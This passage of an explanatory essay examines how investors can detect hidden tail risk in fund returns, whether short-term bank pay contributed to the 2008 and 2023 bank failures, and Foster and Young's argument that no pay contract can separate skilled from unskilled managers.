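Picking the top performer adds a further bias, which is why the best of Lo's thirty unskilled funds had an expected score of 2.04. The best fund's score falls between 1.2 and 3.1 in 95% of cases, so an investor who looks only at that fund will nearly always see an impressive score.

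Statisticians have simple ways to correct for choosing a share because it did well. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, tested the shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company. They calculated a p-value of 0.00095, meaning that a share with no alpha would have less than one chance in a thousand of doing so well. But they had picked Berkshire because it was famous for its returns. If it was the best of 500 shares, the p-value has to be multiplied by 500, which gives 0.475, too high to be evidence of alpha.

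That correction is much less useful for the invented strategy, because it guards against rare flukes and most of these managers have a clean five-year record.

### A manipulation-proof measure

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with Goetzmann and Spiegel, found that managers could substantially inflate the popular measures even when trading costs were high. They proposed a replacement. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives its formula, which for monthly returns is

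score = 12/(1 − ρ) × ln(average of x^(1 − ρ)).

Here x is the fund's growth in one month relative to cash, so a gain of 0.5% over cash means x is 1.005. A score of 6% means the fund was worth as much to the investor as a safe asset paying 6 percentage points a year more than cash.

The parameter ρ is the investor's risk aversion and determines how heavily large losses count. With ρ at 3, a good month of the invented strategy contributes 0.99 to the average and a crash month contributes 3.92. A higher average means a lower score, because 1 − ρ is negative. One crash in five years lowers the score from about 6% to −23%.

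Analysts generally set ρ between 2 and 4. They can also derive it from the benchmark, roughly by dividing the benchmark's expected return over cash by its variance. For an index that is expected to beat cash by 6% a year with a standard deviation of 15%, this gives 2.7. At that value, the benchmark is the best holding for someone with no special information.

The proof shows that a manager without superior information cannot raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, whether by selling options, smoothing the reported returns or changing the level of risk halfway through. But an expected score is an average over all possible outcomes. With ρ at 3, the five-year scores of the thousand managers average about −11%, consistent with the proof, while the 547 who haven't crashed score about 6% each. Raising ρ to 4 penalizes crashes more but hardly changes the scores of those who haven't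 crashed.

### The doubt ratio

Rácz also describes the doubt ratio, which Brown and colleagues devised in 2010 to find suspicious funds. It is approximately

1 + 2 × average excess return ÷ variance of the excess return.

The doubt ratio is roughly the value of ρ at which the fund's manipulation-proof score falls to zero, or how risk-averse an investor would have to be to turn the fund down. Empirical estimates of people's risk aversion usually lie between 0.2 and 10, so a doubt ratio above 150 suggests that the returns are too good to be true. Brown and colleagues found 34 funds above that level among 1,710. Other statistical tests for manipulated returns flagged 27 of the 34.

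The doubt ratio is good at finding suspiciously smooth returns, but a fund with hidden tail risk need not have smooth returns. Five years of the noisy version without a crash give a ratio of 101, below the threshold. If the manager doubles the position with borrowed money, the average return doubles and the variance quadruples, so the ratio falls to about 51. The fund looks less suspicious, though it would lose 99% of its value in a crash. Capital Decimation Partners would also have passed, since Lo's monthly figures up to July 1998, just before its first large loss, give a doubt ratio of a little over 60.

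### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Another approach keeps the Sharpe ratio and corrects it. In slides called *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) complained that the ordinary ratio overstates skill when returns have occasional large losses. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this and for picking the best of many attempts. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula as

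DSR = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4)].

S is the observed Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. S₀ is the ratio expected from the best of N attempts without skill. Skewness, γ₃, is negative when extreme results are mostly losses, and kurtosis, γ₄, is high when extreme results are common. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, and analysts often look for at least 95%.

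The correction for the number of attempts can be severe. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* tested trading strategies over 139 days after 545 trials of various kinds. That put S₀ at 0.26 a day, equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4, and none of the strategies came close. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) searched 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best rule had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, so luck alone could easily explain its performance.

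The correction for extreme losses works less well here, because analysts have to estimate skewness and kurtosis from the record. The noisy version of the invented strategy has a true skewness of about −9 and a true kurtosis of about 91, but in a crash-free record the estimates are close to 0 and 3, the values for a normal distribution. An investor who chose the fund from a group of ten would calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio of 98% after five years without a crash. The study of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola has a similar limitation because it left the COVID-19 period out of the sample. A separate adjustment for skewness and kurtosis then moved the Sharpe ratio only from 0.28 to 0.281.

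Bailey and López de Prado's *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* also calculates how long a track record needs to be, and requires a longer one when returns have negative skewness and fat tails. But with the values from a crash-free record, 14 months would be enough to declare the manager of the noisy version skilled.

The table gives the results for five years of the noisy version, with and without a crash.

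| Measure | No crash | One crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Monthly value at risk (99% level, normal distribution) | 1.8% | 15% |
| Manipulation-proof score (ρ = 3) | 6% | −23% |
| Doubt ratio | 101 | −0.6 |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio (best of ten) | 98% | 1% |

None of the measures gives a clear warning before the crash, though nearly all of them do afterward. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) argues that the Sharpe ratio is still useful for ranking managers if investors apply the proper corrections. That seems right for funds whose worst months are already in the record.

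### A test that allows for a hidden crash

Foster and colleagues designed a test for alpha that allows for losses that haven't happened yet. They remove the return on cash and the effect of the market from a fund's returns, then compound what is left. If the fund has no alpha, a dollar invested this way should on average still be worth a dollar, however the manager arranges the gains and losses. The chance that it has grown to $20 or more is then at most 5%, since otherwise the average would be above a dollar. So a fund that has multiplied the money by 20 passes the test at the 95% level.

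Under the t-test, the usual test of significance, five clean years of the noisy version would have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of arising by luck. The same record fails the new test badly because the money has grown by a factor of only 1.35. At 0.5% a month, it takes 50 years to grow by a factor of 20.

Foster and colleagues make the test more powerful by applying it to an imaginary, leveraged version of the fund. They estimate that for funds whose returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the leveraged test loses less than 30% of the power of the best possible test at the 1% level. Leverage helps less when a fund may be hiding a crash, because it must be low enough that the imaginary investor can't lose more than the whole investment. For the invented strategy, the limit is about double leverage, which cuts the wait to 25 years, in line with the 299 months calculated earlier.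 An investor who doesn't know how large the loss could be has to assume no leverage and wait the full 50 years, even if the manager is honest and skilled.

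## Did short-term pay cause the hidden risks that brought down banks in 2008 and 2023?

Banks have the same trouble judging their traders as investors have judging hedge funds. Banks pay annual bonuses on profits that may come from risks whose losses are still years away. In August 2005, Rajan warned that this kind of pay was making the whole financial system more dangerous. He said this at the central bankers' annual conference in Jackson Hole, which that year looked back on Alan Greenspan's chairmanship of the US Federal Reserve.

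### Rajan's warning

In his speech *The Greenspan Era* (2005), Rajan said that bankers in the 1950s and 1960s were extremely cautious because they had little to gain from risk and a lot to lose. Bank managers earned largely fixed salaries. Regulation kept competition low, so shareholders had no need to offer big bonuses. A manager who made bad loans might also frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

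Deregulation brought competition, and pay began to depend on results. Rajan was thinking mainly of the managers of mutual funds, hedge funds and pension funds. Because investors join a successful fund faster than they leave a poor one, the manager's fees rise steeply with good results and fall more gently with bad ones, a pattern economists call convex pay. Suppose a manager's pay rises by $1 million if the fund beats its rivals by 10% and falls by $400,000 if it lags them by 10%. A coin toss between those two results adds nothing to the fund's expected return, but it adds $300,000 to the manager's expected pay.

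Investors also compare managers with one another, which encourages herding as well as hidden tail risk. A manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market and find another job, whereas one who loses alone looks incompetent. Rajan thought the two habits would reinforce each other in a boom, because managers would take on the risk of a sudden fall in prices and feel safe when their rivals were taking it too.

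Rajan argued that investors don't insist on better contracts partly because a fund's existing investors benefit when a good short-term record attracts new money. The fund can then spread its costs over more people, so existing investors have little reason to discourage a manager from chasing such a record.

Rajan proposed that top managers invest about 10% of their pay in the assets they manage and leave it there until a year after they quit. In the longer paper, he suggests a holding period of several years, to cover a good part of an asset-price cycle. Some managers were already doing something similar. He reports that 811 of the 2,364 hedge-fund managers in one database said they had money in their own funds. But he didn't expect the proposal to solve the problem, and pointed out that the managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, had owned large stakes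 in it.

Rajan's speech was not well received. In his reply, *Jackson Hole Conference* (2005), Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, the view that private interest and new technology generally make the economy better off, provided that the wider economy is stable. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite". In *Last laugh for the luddite*, the journalist Ben Chu later called Rajan's claim to have foreseen the crisis "unimpeachable". Rajan's forecast was more cautious than this suggests. He said that a catastrophic meltdown had become more likely, though the probability was still small, and that nobody would know how serious the danger was until something tested the system.

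US mortgage defaults began to spread in 2007. The following January, Rajan returned to the subject in *Bankers' pay is deeply flawed* (2008). Morgan Stanley had just announced a $9.4 billion charge for a single quarter and increased its bonus pool by 18%. Its chief executive took no bonus for 2007, but he had received $40 million for 2006. Rajan now wanted banks to put a significant part of each bonus in escrow, where the employee couldn't touch it, and pay it out only long after the work that earned it.

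### How UBS lost $21.7 billion on its safest securities

The Swiss bank UBS lost more on US mortgages than most of its competitors, and its largest losses came from a position that almost everyone there considered safe.

A mortgage-backed security collects the payments on thousands of home loans and divides them into slices. The bottom slice takes the first losses and earns the most interest. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools slices of many mortgage securities, often fairly risky ones, and divides that pool into new slices. The top slice, known as "super senior", loses money only after every slice below it has lost everything. Rating agencies gave it AAA, their highest grade.

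UBS had a desk that built CDOs and sold them to investors. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the super senior slices paid so little interest that they were hard to sell, so the desk kept them. UBS could borrow cheaply because it had an excellent credit rating, and it funded all its businesses on the same cheap terms, however risky or hard to sell their investments were. The desk earned the small gap between the interest on the slices and the cost of the funding, and it booked that return as profit at once. The gap was so small that the desk needed an enormous position to earn much from it, and by the time the crisis began, it held about $50 billion.

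The commission does not give the desk's profit margin. In his column, Rajan says that AAA slices of CDOs paid 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more than company bonds with the same rating. If the desk kept 0.5% a year, which is probably generous for the very top slices, it would have made $250 million a year. If a tenth of that went to bonuses, its staff would have shared $25 million a year. UBS eventually wrote down its super senior CDOs by $21.7 billion, or about 87 years of that profit.

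The desk did insure some slices with companies that specialise in guaranteeing bonds. It covered others with a cheaper hedge that paid only for losses up to 2% to 4% of the position's value, but the write-downs came to about 43% of the $50 billion. The full insurance was also weak, because a fall in the value of the CDOs made the insurers more likely to fail.

UBS's risk reports nevertheless treated a hedged position as having no risk. Its value-at-risk model gave the slices almost no weight because they were rated AAA, and the reports to senior managers showed only what was left after subtracting hedges, so the $50 billion hardly appeared in them. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an account in the trade press, adds that the model relied on five years of data from good times, in effect a record without a crash.

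(In 2005, Rajan had expected banks to be left holding the first-loss slice of the loans they packaged, which is the riskiest. At UBS it was the safest slice that did the most damage. This fits his theory better than his own example did, because the danger of a first-loss slice is easy to see.)

UBS admitted in its report to shareholders, which Lanka Business Online quotes, that pay gave employees "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term". Pay fell after the losses, at least at the top. InvestmentNews' *UBS chairman takes 90% pay cut* reports that the chairman received 2.6 million Swiss francs for 2007, while three executives who had lost their jobs over the subprime losses received 33 million between them.

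But the Swiss regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to earn a higher bonus. They seem to have trusted their hedges. The desk added to its holdings in the second quarter of 2007, when trouble in the housing market was already visible, and its managers considered asking for permission to add more. By then, UBS's own research analysts were publishing warnings about subprime loans, including one in a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they didn't expect AAA securities to be affected.

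But the regulator's test was very demanding, because people can respond to a bonus without meaning any harm and without it being their only motive. At UBS the pressure came from targets as much as from pay. The board wanted the investment bank to catch up with its rivals while taking little risk, and it repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits and for loans to heavily indebted companies. Super senior CDOs met both demands because they produced profit and appeared to carry no risk. A bank that rejects the risks it can see and rewards profit will end up with more of the risks it can't see, even if everyone involved is honest.

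The unit that managed UBS's spare cash is another example. The bank expected this unit to make a profit of its own. Holding cash would have lost it money, so it invested in AAA securities backed by mortgages and other loans, assuming it could sell them within a month. When the crisis came, it couldn't sell them at an acceptable price, and UBS wrote down its emergency reserves by almost $2 billion.

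### What executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman

In 2008, the US investment bank Bear Stearns had to sell itself to JPMorgan for a fraction of its earlier value, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt six months later. Many commentators thought these two cases disproved the theory that short-term pay caused the hidden risks, reasoning that no chief executive would risk so much of his own wealth for a bonus. The chief executive of Bear Stearns owned shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak, and he got $61 million for them. Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million on paper.

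In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the executives had already taken out since 2000. At each firm, they followed the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other executives with the highest pay in 2007. Nearly all the figures come from documents the firms and executives had to file with the securities regulator.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 (millions of 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
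| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what remained after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

The executives as a group therefore made a large net gain, while someone who had held the shares throughout lost most of the investment. Only one of the ten had a net loss, probably because his earlier pay was missing from the public record. Neither firm took back any of the bonuses it had paid on "record" earnings that soon disappeared.

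Both firms made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. But most of these executives had been at the top for a long time, so another batch of old shares became free to sell each year, and they sold some in every year of the period. They therefore always had a reason to care about the current share price. Lehman also gave its executives stock options that they could use once the share price passed certain levels, which it usually did within a year of the grant.

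Bebchuk and colleagues note that the executives clearly didn't see the collapse coming, since they could have sold far more shares in 2007 than they did. They conclude from the figures only that the executives had an incentive to accept a higher risk of disaster at some unknown date, not that any of them acted on it.

Two failed firms are also a poor sample, because executives at banks that survived may have taken out as much money. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) extended the analysis to fourteen of the largest US financial institutions. They mostly agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues and concluded that pay had contributed to excessive risk-taking.

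### Chief executives who lost money with their shareholders

If badly designed pay caused the losses, banks whose chief executives had better incentives should have done better in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 US banks. They measured each chief executive's incentives at the end of 2006, mainly by how many dollars he or she would gain from a 1% rise in the bank's share price, and then looked at the bank's performance up to the end of 2008.

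They found instead that banks did worse where the chief executive had more at stake. An increase of one standard deviation in the stake was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and stock options had no clear connection with the losses, though pay consultants and regulators had blamed both.

The chief executives also lost money. On average, they held shares worth $61.5 million at the end of 2006 and lost $31.5 million on them. A few very large holdings pull up this average, and the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of these shares during the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for private deals that would have protected executives from a falling share price, and found none. They conclude that the chief executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders, and that the risks turned out badly.

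These results conflict less than they seem to with the figures for Bear Stearns and Lehman. Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted share sales only from 2007 onward, whereas Bebchuk and colleagues counted them from 2000. Lehman's chief executive made $461 million from share sales over the longer period and lost another fortune in the crash.

A large shareholding may also be a poor incentive, because it gives a chief executive the same interests as the shareholders, and shareholders of a bank may themselves want a lot of risk. Banks run mostly on borrowed money, so shareholders keep the gains from a risky bet, while lenders, deposit insurers and sometimes taxpayers bear part of the loss. Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention earlier research on this conflict. If it was important before 2008, we would expect the banks with the best-aligned chief executives to do worst, as they did. The study is therefore good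 evidence against the idea that chief executives cheated their shareholders, but much weaker evidence that incentives had nothing to do with the crisis.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that chief executives who own shares should care about the long run, because in an efficient market the share price already reflects it. But investors can only price risks they know about. UBS's own directors didn't know about the $50 billion, so its shareholders were unlikely to price it correctly. When tail risk is hidden, a rising share price reflects only the results before any crash, and paying executives in shares rewards them for those results.

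Almost all of this evidence concerns people at the very top. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also checked the four executives below the CEO at each bank and found no link between their incentives and the losses. But even these executives may have ranked far above the staff who built CDOs. Traders and mortgage staff made many of the decisions, and US banks don't have to publish their individual pay. This is probably the largest gap in the research.

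### Did the people selling mortgages believe in them?

One way around the lack of pay data is to look at what mid-level staff did with their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public property records to trace the homes of 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation, most of them drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared this group with lawyers and with share analysts who didn't cover housebuilders. The analysts were useful because they also worked in finance and earned bonuses.

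Someone who expected a housing crash might have sold their home and rented, or at least avoided buying a second one. On average, the securitisation staff did neither in 2004–2006, and some groups were especially aggressive in buying more property. Cheng and colleagues conclude that any explanation of the crisis based on incentives must also allow for mistaken beliefs.

This is the best evidence that the people closest to the mortgage market weren't knowingly selling products they expected to fail, but it doesn't settle what they thought about the loans themselves. A banker might know that many subprime borrowers would default and still expect house prices in a wealthy suburb of New York to hold up. Pay can also shape beliefs, since it is difficult to stay sceptical about a product for years while earning a living from it. Bankers' house purchases would look the same whether they were optimistic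 before taking the job or became optimistic because of it.

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions*, also favour mistaken beliefs as the explanation, especially beliefs about house prices. They reproduce a 2005 forecast by Lehman's analysts of losses on a pool of subprime mortgages. The analysts gave a 5% probability to their worst case, "meltdown", in which house prices would fall by 5% a year for three years and the pool would lose about 17%.

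The analysts understood fairly well what a fall in house prices would do. Foote and colleagues attribute the low probability they gave it to excessive optimism. They may be right, though a single crash can't prove that a 5% estimate was wrong. Short-term pay is dangerous when disaster seems this unlikely. A trader who honestly puts the chance of disaster at 5% can expect to collect the bonus 95% of the time, and so can have reason to buy too much without being ignorant or dishonest.

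*Why Housing?* (2012), a post on the legal blog Credit Slips, puts much more weight on incentives. It presents the argument that the bubble grew because mortgage finance moved from securities backed by government-sponsored agencies to private securities without that backing. Investors knew little about the loans inside the private securities, and intermediaries could exploit this for short-term gain. On this account, over-optimistic beliefs about house prices came partly from the easy lending that those intermediaries had financed.

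### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed within two months in the spring of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, the clearest example, had taken in a large volume of deposits when interest rates were very low and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When rates rose, the bonds lost value. Depositors became nervous and withdrew their money faster than the bank could raise cash.

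This was a very old kind of tail risk. Rajan wrote in a 2008 column that Northern Rock, a British lender that had failed the year before, borrowed for short periods, lent for long ones and prayed that it would never run short of cash. It is less clear that the risk was hidden. Silicon Valley Bank disclosed the unrealised losses on its bonds in the notes to its published accounts. Few people foresaw how quickly its depositors would withdraw their money.

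Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine pay at the three banks. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025) reports that between January 2021 and March 2023, their top executives received about $130 million in stock awards and disposed of shares worth about $214 million. One of the banks paid bonuses on the day it failed.

GAO also compared the three failed banks with eight others of similar size and business, and executive pay was structured similarly. At the failed banks, a median of 86% of executives' pay depended on performance, against 83% at the others. All eleven had features meant to discourage excessive risk, and most included careful risk management among the goals that determined pay. Executives at two of the failed banks disposed of over $17 million in shares in the first quarter of 2023, but this looks more like a yearly routine than an attempt to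 get out before the banks failed, because they had disposed of a similar amount in the same quarter of 2022.

The comparison does show that the general structure of pay did not distinguish the banks that failed from the others. If a high share of incentive pay were enough to ruin a bank, the other eight should have been in serious trouble too.

Comparing these eleven banks' contracts can't show that the pay was harmless. Suppose the same kind of contract had led all eleven to take a risk that gave each a 25% chance of failing. About three would fail, and their contracts would look just like those of the eight survivors. To find the effect of pay, researchers need banks that pay in clearly different ways, and these eleven didn't. The study by Fahlenbrach and Stulz has some of the same weakness, because it can also miss an incentive that all the banks share.

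The 86% and 83% are also very broad measures, which put a cash bonus for one good year in the same category as shares that an executive must hold for several. The targets matter too. All the banks used financial measures such as return on equity, which is profit divided by shareholders' capital. A bank can raise that figure by borrowing more or by buying long-term bonds that pay a little extra interest, and neither looks like a mistake in a calm year.

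Between 2017 and 2022, supervisors examined executive pay at 15 of the 21 large banks in another part of GAO's review and raised concerns at eight. One of the eight was the parent company of a bank that failed before the parent had finished correcting the problem. Regulators still have not finished the general rule on bank pay that Congress ordered in 2010.

### Incentives, beliefs or selection?

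Mistaken beliefs best explain what individual bankers thought they were doing before the 2008 crisis. Chief executives kept their shares, securitisation staff bought houses, and UBS's desk bought more CDOs just before those CDOs collapsed. People deliberately running a short-term swindle would have behaved differently in at least one of these cases. Researchers have found little evidence of conscious gambling with other people's money, at least among the bankers they have been able to study.

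Mistakes alone don't explain why so many banks made the same one on such a large scale. Investors can be too cautious as well as too optimistic, and some bankers in 2006 thought mortgage securities were too risky. While the boom lasted, those who thought the securities were safe reported higher profits, and banks gave them more money to invest. Short-term pay contributed by rewarding the optimists every year and letting them keep their bonuses when the losses came. At UBS, cheap internal funding and risk reports that missed the danger contributed as much, and would have done so even if everyone had been on a fixed salary.

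This makes selection the most convincing link between honest mistakes and enormous losses, but the evidence for it comes mainly from accounts of single banks such as UBS. Nobody seems to have measured how often banks promoted or funded people because of hidden tail risk. Pay probably made the losses of 2008 larger, but we can't estimate by how much from these studies. The case that pay contributed to the 2023 failures is weaker, because the banks' main risk was fairly visible and the pay data don't distinguish them from banks that survived.

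Rajan's escrow proposal can deter only traders who recognize the risk. If the bonus arrives after five years, a trader has good reason to avoid a position that she knows may cause large losses in three, but she will still buy it if she sincerely believes it is safe.

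## Can any pay contract remove the incentive to hide tail risk?

In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young concluded that no way of paying managers can separate the skilled from the unskilled on the basis of returns alone. They had asked whether investors could write a contract that would keep out con artists, who know what they are doing and so ought to be easier to deter than traders with honest but mistaken beliefs. An earlier version of their answer appeared in a 2007 working paper, revised in 2008.

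They distinguish this separation problem from the alignment problem, which is how to give a manager the same interests as the investors. Some contracts go a long way towards alignment, but separation is much harder. The working paper introduces the separation problem with a fictional fund manager called Oz.

### Oz's fund

Oz raises $100 million and aims to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10% a year. The fund will run for five years, and investors can leave at the end of any year. It charges the usual 2% management fee and 20% performance fee.

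On the first business day of the year, Oz sells bets on an event that has a 10% chance of happening by year-end, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. Each bet pays the buyer $1 million if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a fair price is $100,000. Oz puts all the money, including the proceeds from the bets, into Treasury bills that yield 4%. He sells only as many bets as he could pay out in full. If he sells *c* bets, he has 100 + 0.1*c* million dollars and may owe *c* million, so he sells about 111 bets.

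If the event doesn't happen, which has a 90% chance, the $111 million grows to about $115.5 million and the fund reports a return of 15.5%. Oz takes $2 million as his management fee and another $2.3 million for beating the return on the bills, which leaves investors with a gain of 11.2%. If the event does happen, Oz pays $111 million to the buyers of the bets, and only about $4.5 million of interest remains.

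Because the bets are fairly priced, they add almost nothing to the fund's average return. Investors earn an average of about 4.4% a year before fees and about 0.4% after fees, compared with the 4% they could have earned from the bills.

Oz can expect more than $19 million in fees over the five years. His expected fee barely changes each year because the fund grows by 11.2% if it survives, which offsets the 10% chance of a crash. He has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through all five years without a crash, in which case he closes the fund with an excellent record and nobody finds out how he earned it.

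Foster and Young doubt that real managers use a strategy this transparent, though they think more sophisticated versions probably exist. The example is useful because Oz never borrows and can always pay what he owes, so he avoids the margin problems that Capital Decimation Partners had.

### Copying a skilled manager's record

The same trick works for any record. Let *x* be a fund's growth in one year relative to its benchmark, so that a fund that beats the benchmark by 3% has an *x* of 1.03. A manager without skill has an average *x* of 1, whatever he does. Foster and Young's theorem is that he can nevertheless copy any series of excess returns *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ with probability

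1 ÷ (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ).

To see why, suppose the fund holds *w* at the start of a year, measured in units of the benchmark. The manager sells bets that each pay 1 with probability 1 − 1/*x*, and charges the fair price of 1 − 1/*x*. He can cover *c* bets, where *c* = *w* + (1 − 1/*x*)*c*, so *c* = *xw*. With probability 1/*x* he owes nothing and the fund is worth *xw*, which is the growth he wanted. Otherwise he loses everything. If he repeats this every year, his probability of succeeding every time is the product of the yearly probabilities.

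He can't improve on these odds with fair bets. If the fund had more than a 1/*x* chance of reaching *x* times the benchmark, its average multiple would be above 1, which would require skill. (The test for alpha that requires a dollar to grow to $20 uses the same arithmetic.) Sellers of real index puts may do slightly better, since they seem to receive more than a fair price.

The table gives Foster and Young's figures for the chance that an unskilled manager gets away with it.

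| Excess return faked each year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A manager who fakes 20% a year will probably crash within five years. But beating the benchmark by 3% every year for a decade would impress most investors, and a manager with no skill has a 74% chance of doing it.

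More frequent reports don't help. If investors ask for daily returns, the manager has to copy a much smaller gain each day, and the daily chance of a crash shrinks in proportion. The chance of getting through ten years without a crash is still 74%.

Suppose a skilled manager earns 3% a year above the benchmark for ten years and collects a total fee of *M*. The imitator collects the same fee with probability 74%, so his expected fee is at least 0.74*M*. The skilled manager's fund ends up worth 34% more than the benchmark, while the imitator's is on average worth no more than the benchmark. As a share of the fund's expected final value before fees, the imitator's expected fee is therefore at least as large as the skilled manager's. This holds for any contract that never requires the manager to pay money in.

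Skilled managers can use the trick too, by adding fake alpha to their real alpha. Because starting a fund costs little compared with the possible fees, Foster and Young worried that imitators would flood the industry. They compared the industry to a market for cars with sealed engines, where anyone can build a car that runs beautifully for a while and then breaks down completely. Buyers would stop paying much for any car, including the good ones.

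### Three changes to the contract

Investors could pay the manager only when the fund closes, based on its total return. Suppose a $100 million fund runs for ten years while its benchmark doubles, and the manager gets 20% of any gains above the benchmark's. A manager who fakes returns 3% a year above the benchmark has a 74% chance of receiving $13.8 million and a 26% chance of receiving nothing. Faking 7.2% a year gives him a 50% chance of receiving $40 million.

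This contract is an improvement, because Oz would lose the fees from the years before a crash. But the imitator still has nothing to lose. Foster and Young add that a good record may attract new investors, which makes faking one even more profitable.

Investors could also require the manager to put his own money in the fund, but he could cancel the effect by taking the opposite position elsewhere. Even if investors could prevent this, the stake would cost him nothing on average, because the bets are fair. Suppose he invests $10 million and fakes an extra 3% a year for ten years. His stake has a 74% chance of ending up worth 34% more than the same money in the benchmark, and a 26% chance of being wiped out. On average it matches the benchmark, and he also collects fees from the other investors.

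This argument assumes the manager is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about the average outcome. Foster and Young accept that a cautious manager might choose to fake a different return, but they still think a stake would be a weak deterrent. That seems too pessimistic if the stake is most of what the manager owns, since few people would take a 26% chance of losing their savings on a fair bet. Jiang and Kelly also found that funds were less exposed to tail risk when managers had their own money invested. This suggests stakes discourage tail risk to some extent, but it may only mean that careful managers are more willing to invest in their own funds.

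Foster and Young consider penalties the best approach in theory. The manager puts a deposit *D* in escrow and forfeits it if the fund crashes. Let *F* be the fee for a clean record and *X* the total excess growth over the whole period (1.34 for 3% a year over ten years).

A skilled manager cannot use her skill on money in escrow, so the deposit costs her *D*(*X* − 1) in lost gains, and she takes the job only if *F* > *D*(*X* − 1).

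An unskilled manager wins *F* with probability 1/*X* and loses *D* with probability 1 − 1/*X*. He takes that bet if *F*/*X* > *D*(1 − 1/*X*), which simplifies to *F* > *D*(*X* − 1).

The two conditions are identical, so any deposit large enough to keep out the unskilled manager also keeps out the skilled one. If the fee is $10 million, for example, the deposit has to be about $29 million. The unskilled manager then has a 74% chance of gaining $10 million and a 26% chance of losing $29 million, which averages out to about zero. The skilled manager would have made an extra $10 million by investing the $29 million herself, so she has no reason to run the fund.

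This argument also depends on risk neutrality. With a deposit of $25 million, the skilled manager comes out $1.4 million ahead for certain. The unskilled manager comes out about $1 million ahead on average, but he has a 26% chance of losing the whole deposit, and many con artists would turn that down. A penalty might therefore separate skilled managers from unskilled ones after all. But in practice skilled managers don't earn exactly 3% every year, so they would also risk losing the deposit through bad luck, and few people starting a fund have $25 million to put up.

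Investors can measure performance in a way that an unskilled manager cannot manipulate, as described earlier, but they cannot pay managers according to that measure, a contrast Foster and Young also note. This is because a manager can't lose more money than he has, whereas his score can fall as far as the crash warrants.

### Deferring the bonus

Banks and regulators have mostly settled for holding back part of a bonus for several years and cancelling it if things go wrong. This is milder than escrowed penalties because the trader can lose the held-back bonus but none of their other money.

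The invented strategy described earlier has a 1% chance of crashing each month. Suppose a trader earns a bonus for a crash-free first year but forfeits it if the strategy crashes before the payment date. If the exposure continues, delaying payment by four years cuts the bonus's expected value by 38% (1 − 0.99⁴⁸), and delaying it by seven years cuts it by 57% (1 − 0.99⁸⁴). A trader with no skill will still take the job, because the alternative is no bonus.

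Deferral may have more effect on a trader who has some skill. Suppose she manages $100 million, her bonus is 20% of the first year's return above cash, and she can earn a safe 0.3% a month over cash by honest work. She could instead run the invented strategy, which earns 0.5% a month until it crashes, or do both at once if the trades can share the same capital. The table shows her expected first-year bonus in each case.

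| Expected bonus | Paid at once | Paid after 4 more years | Paid after 7 more years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work only | $0.73 million | $0.73 million | $0.73 million |
| Hidden tail risk only | $1.09 million | $0.67 million | $0.47 million |
| Both | $1.78 million | $1.10 million | $0.76 million |

If she has to choose between honest work and tail risk, a four-year delay is enough to make honest work the better option. But if she can add tail risk to her honest returns, doing so still pays slightly better than honest work alone, even with a seven-year delay.

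These figures also assume that she keeps the position until payday. Someone who sells three-month puts can stop after a lucky year. Three months later the last puts have expired, and the bank learns nothing more about that year by holding the bonus longer. Deferral suits risks that stay on the books, such as UBS's mortgage slices, where the later losses came from the same positions that had earned the profits.

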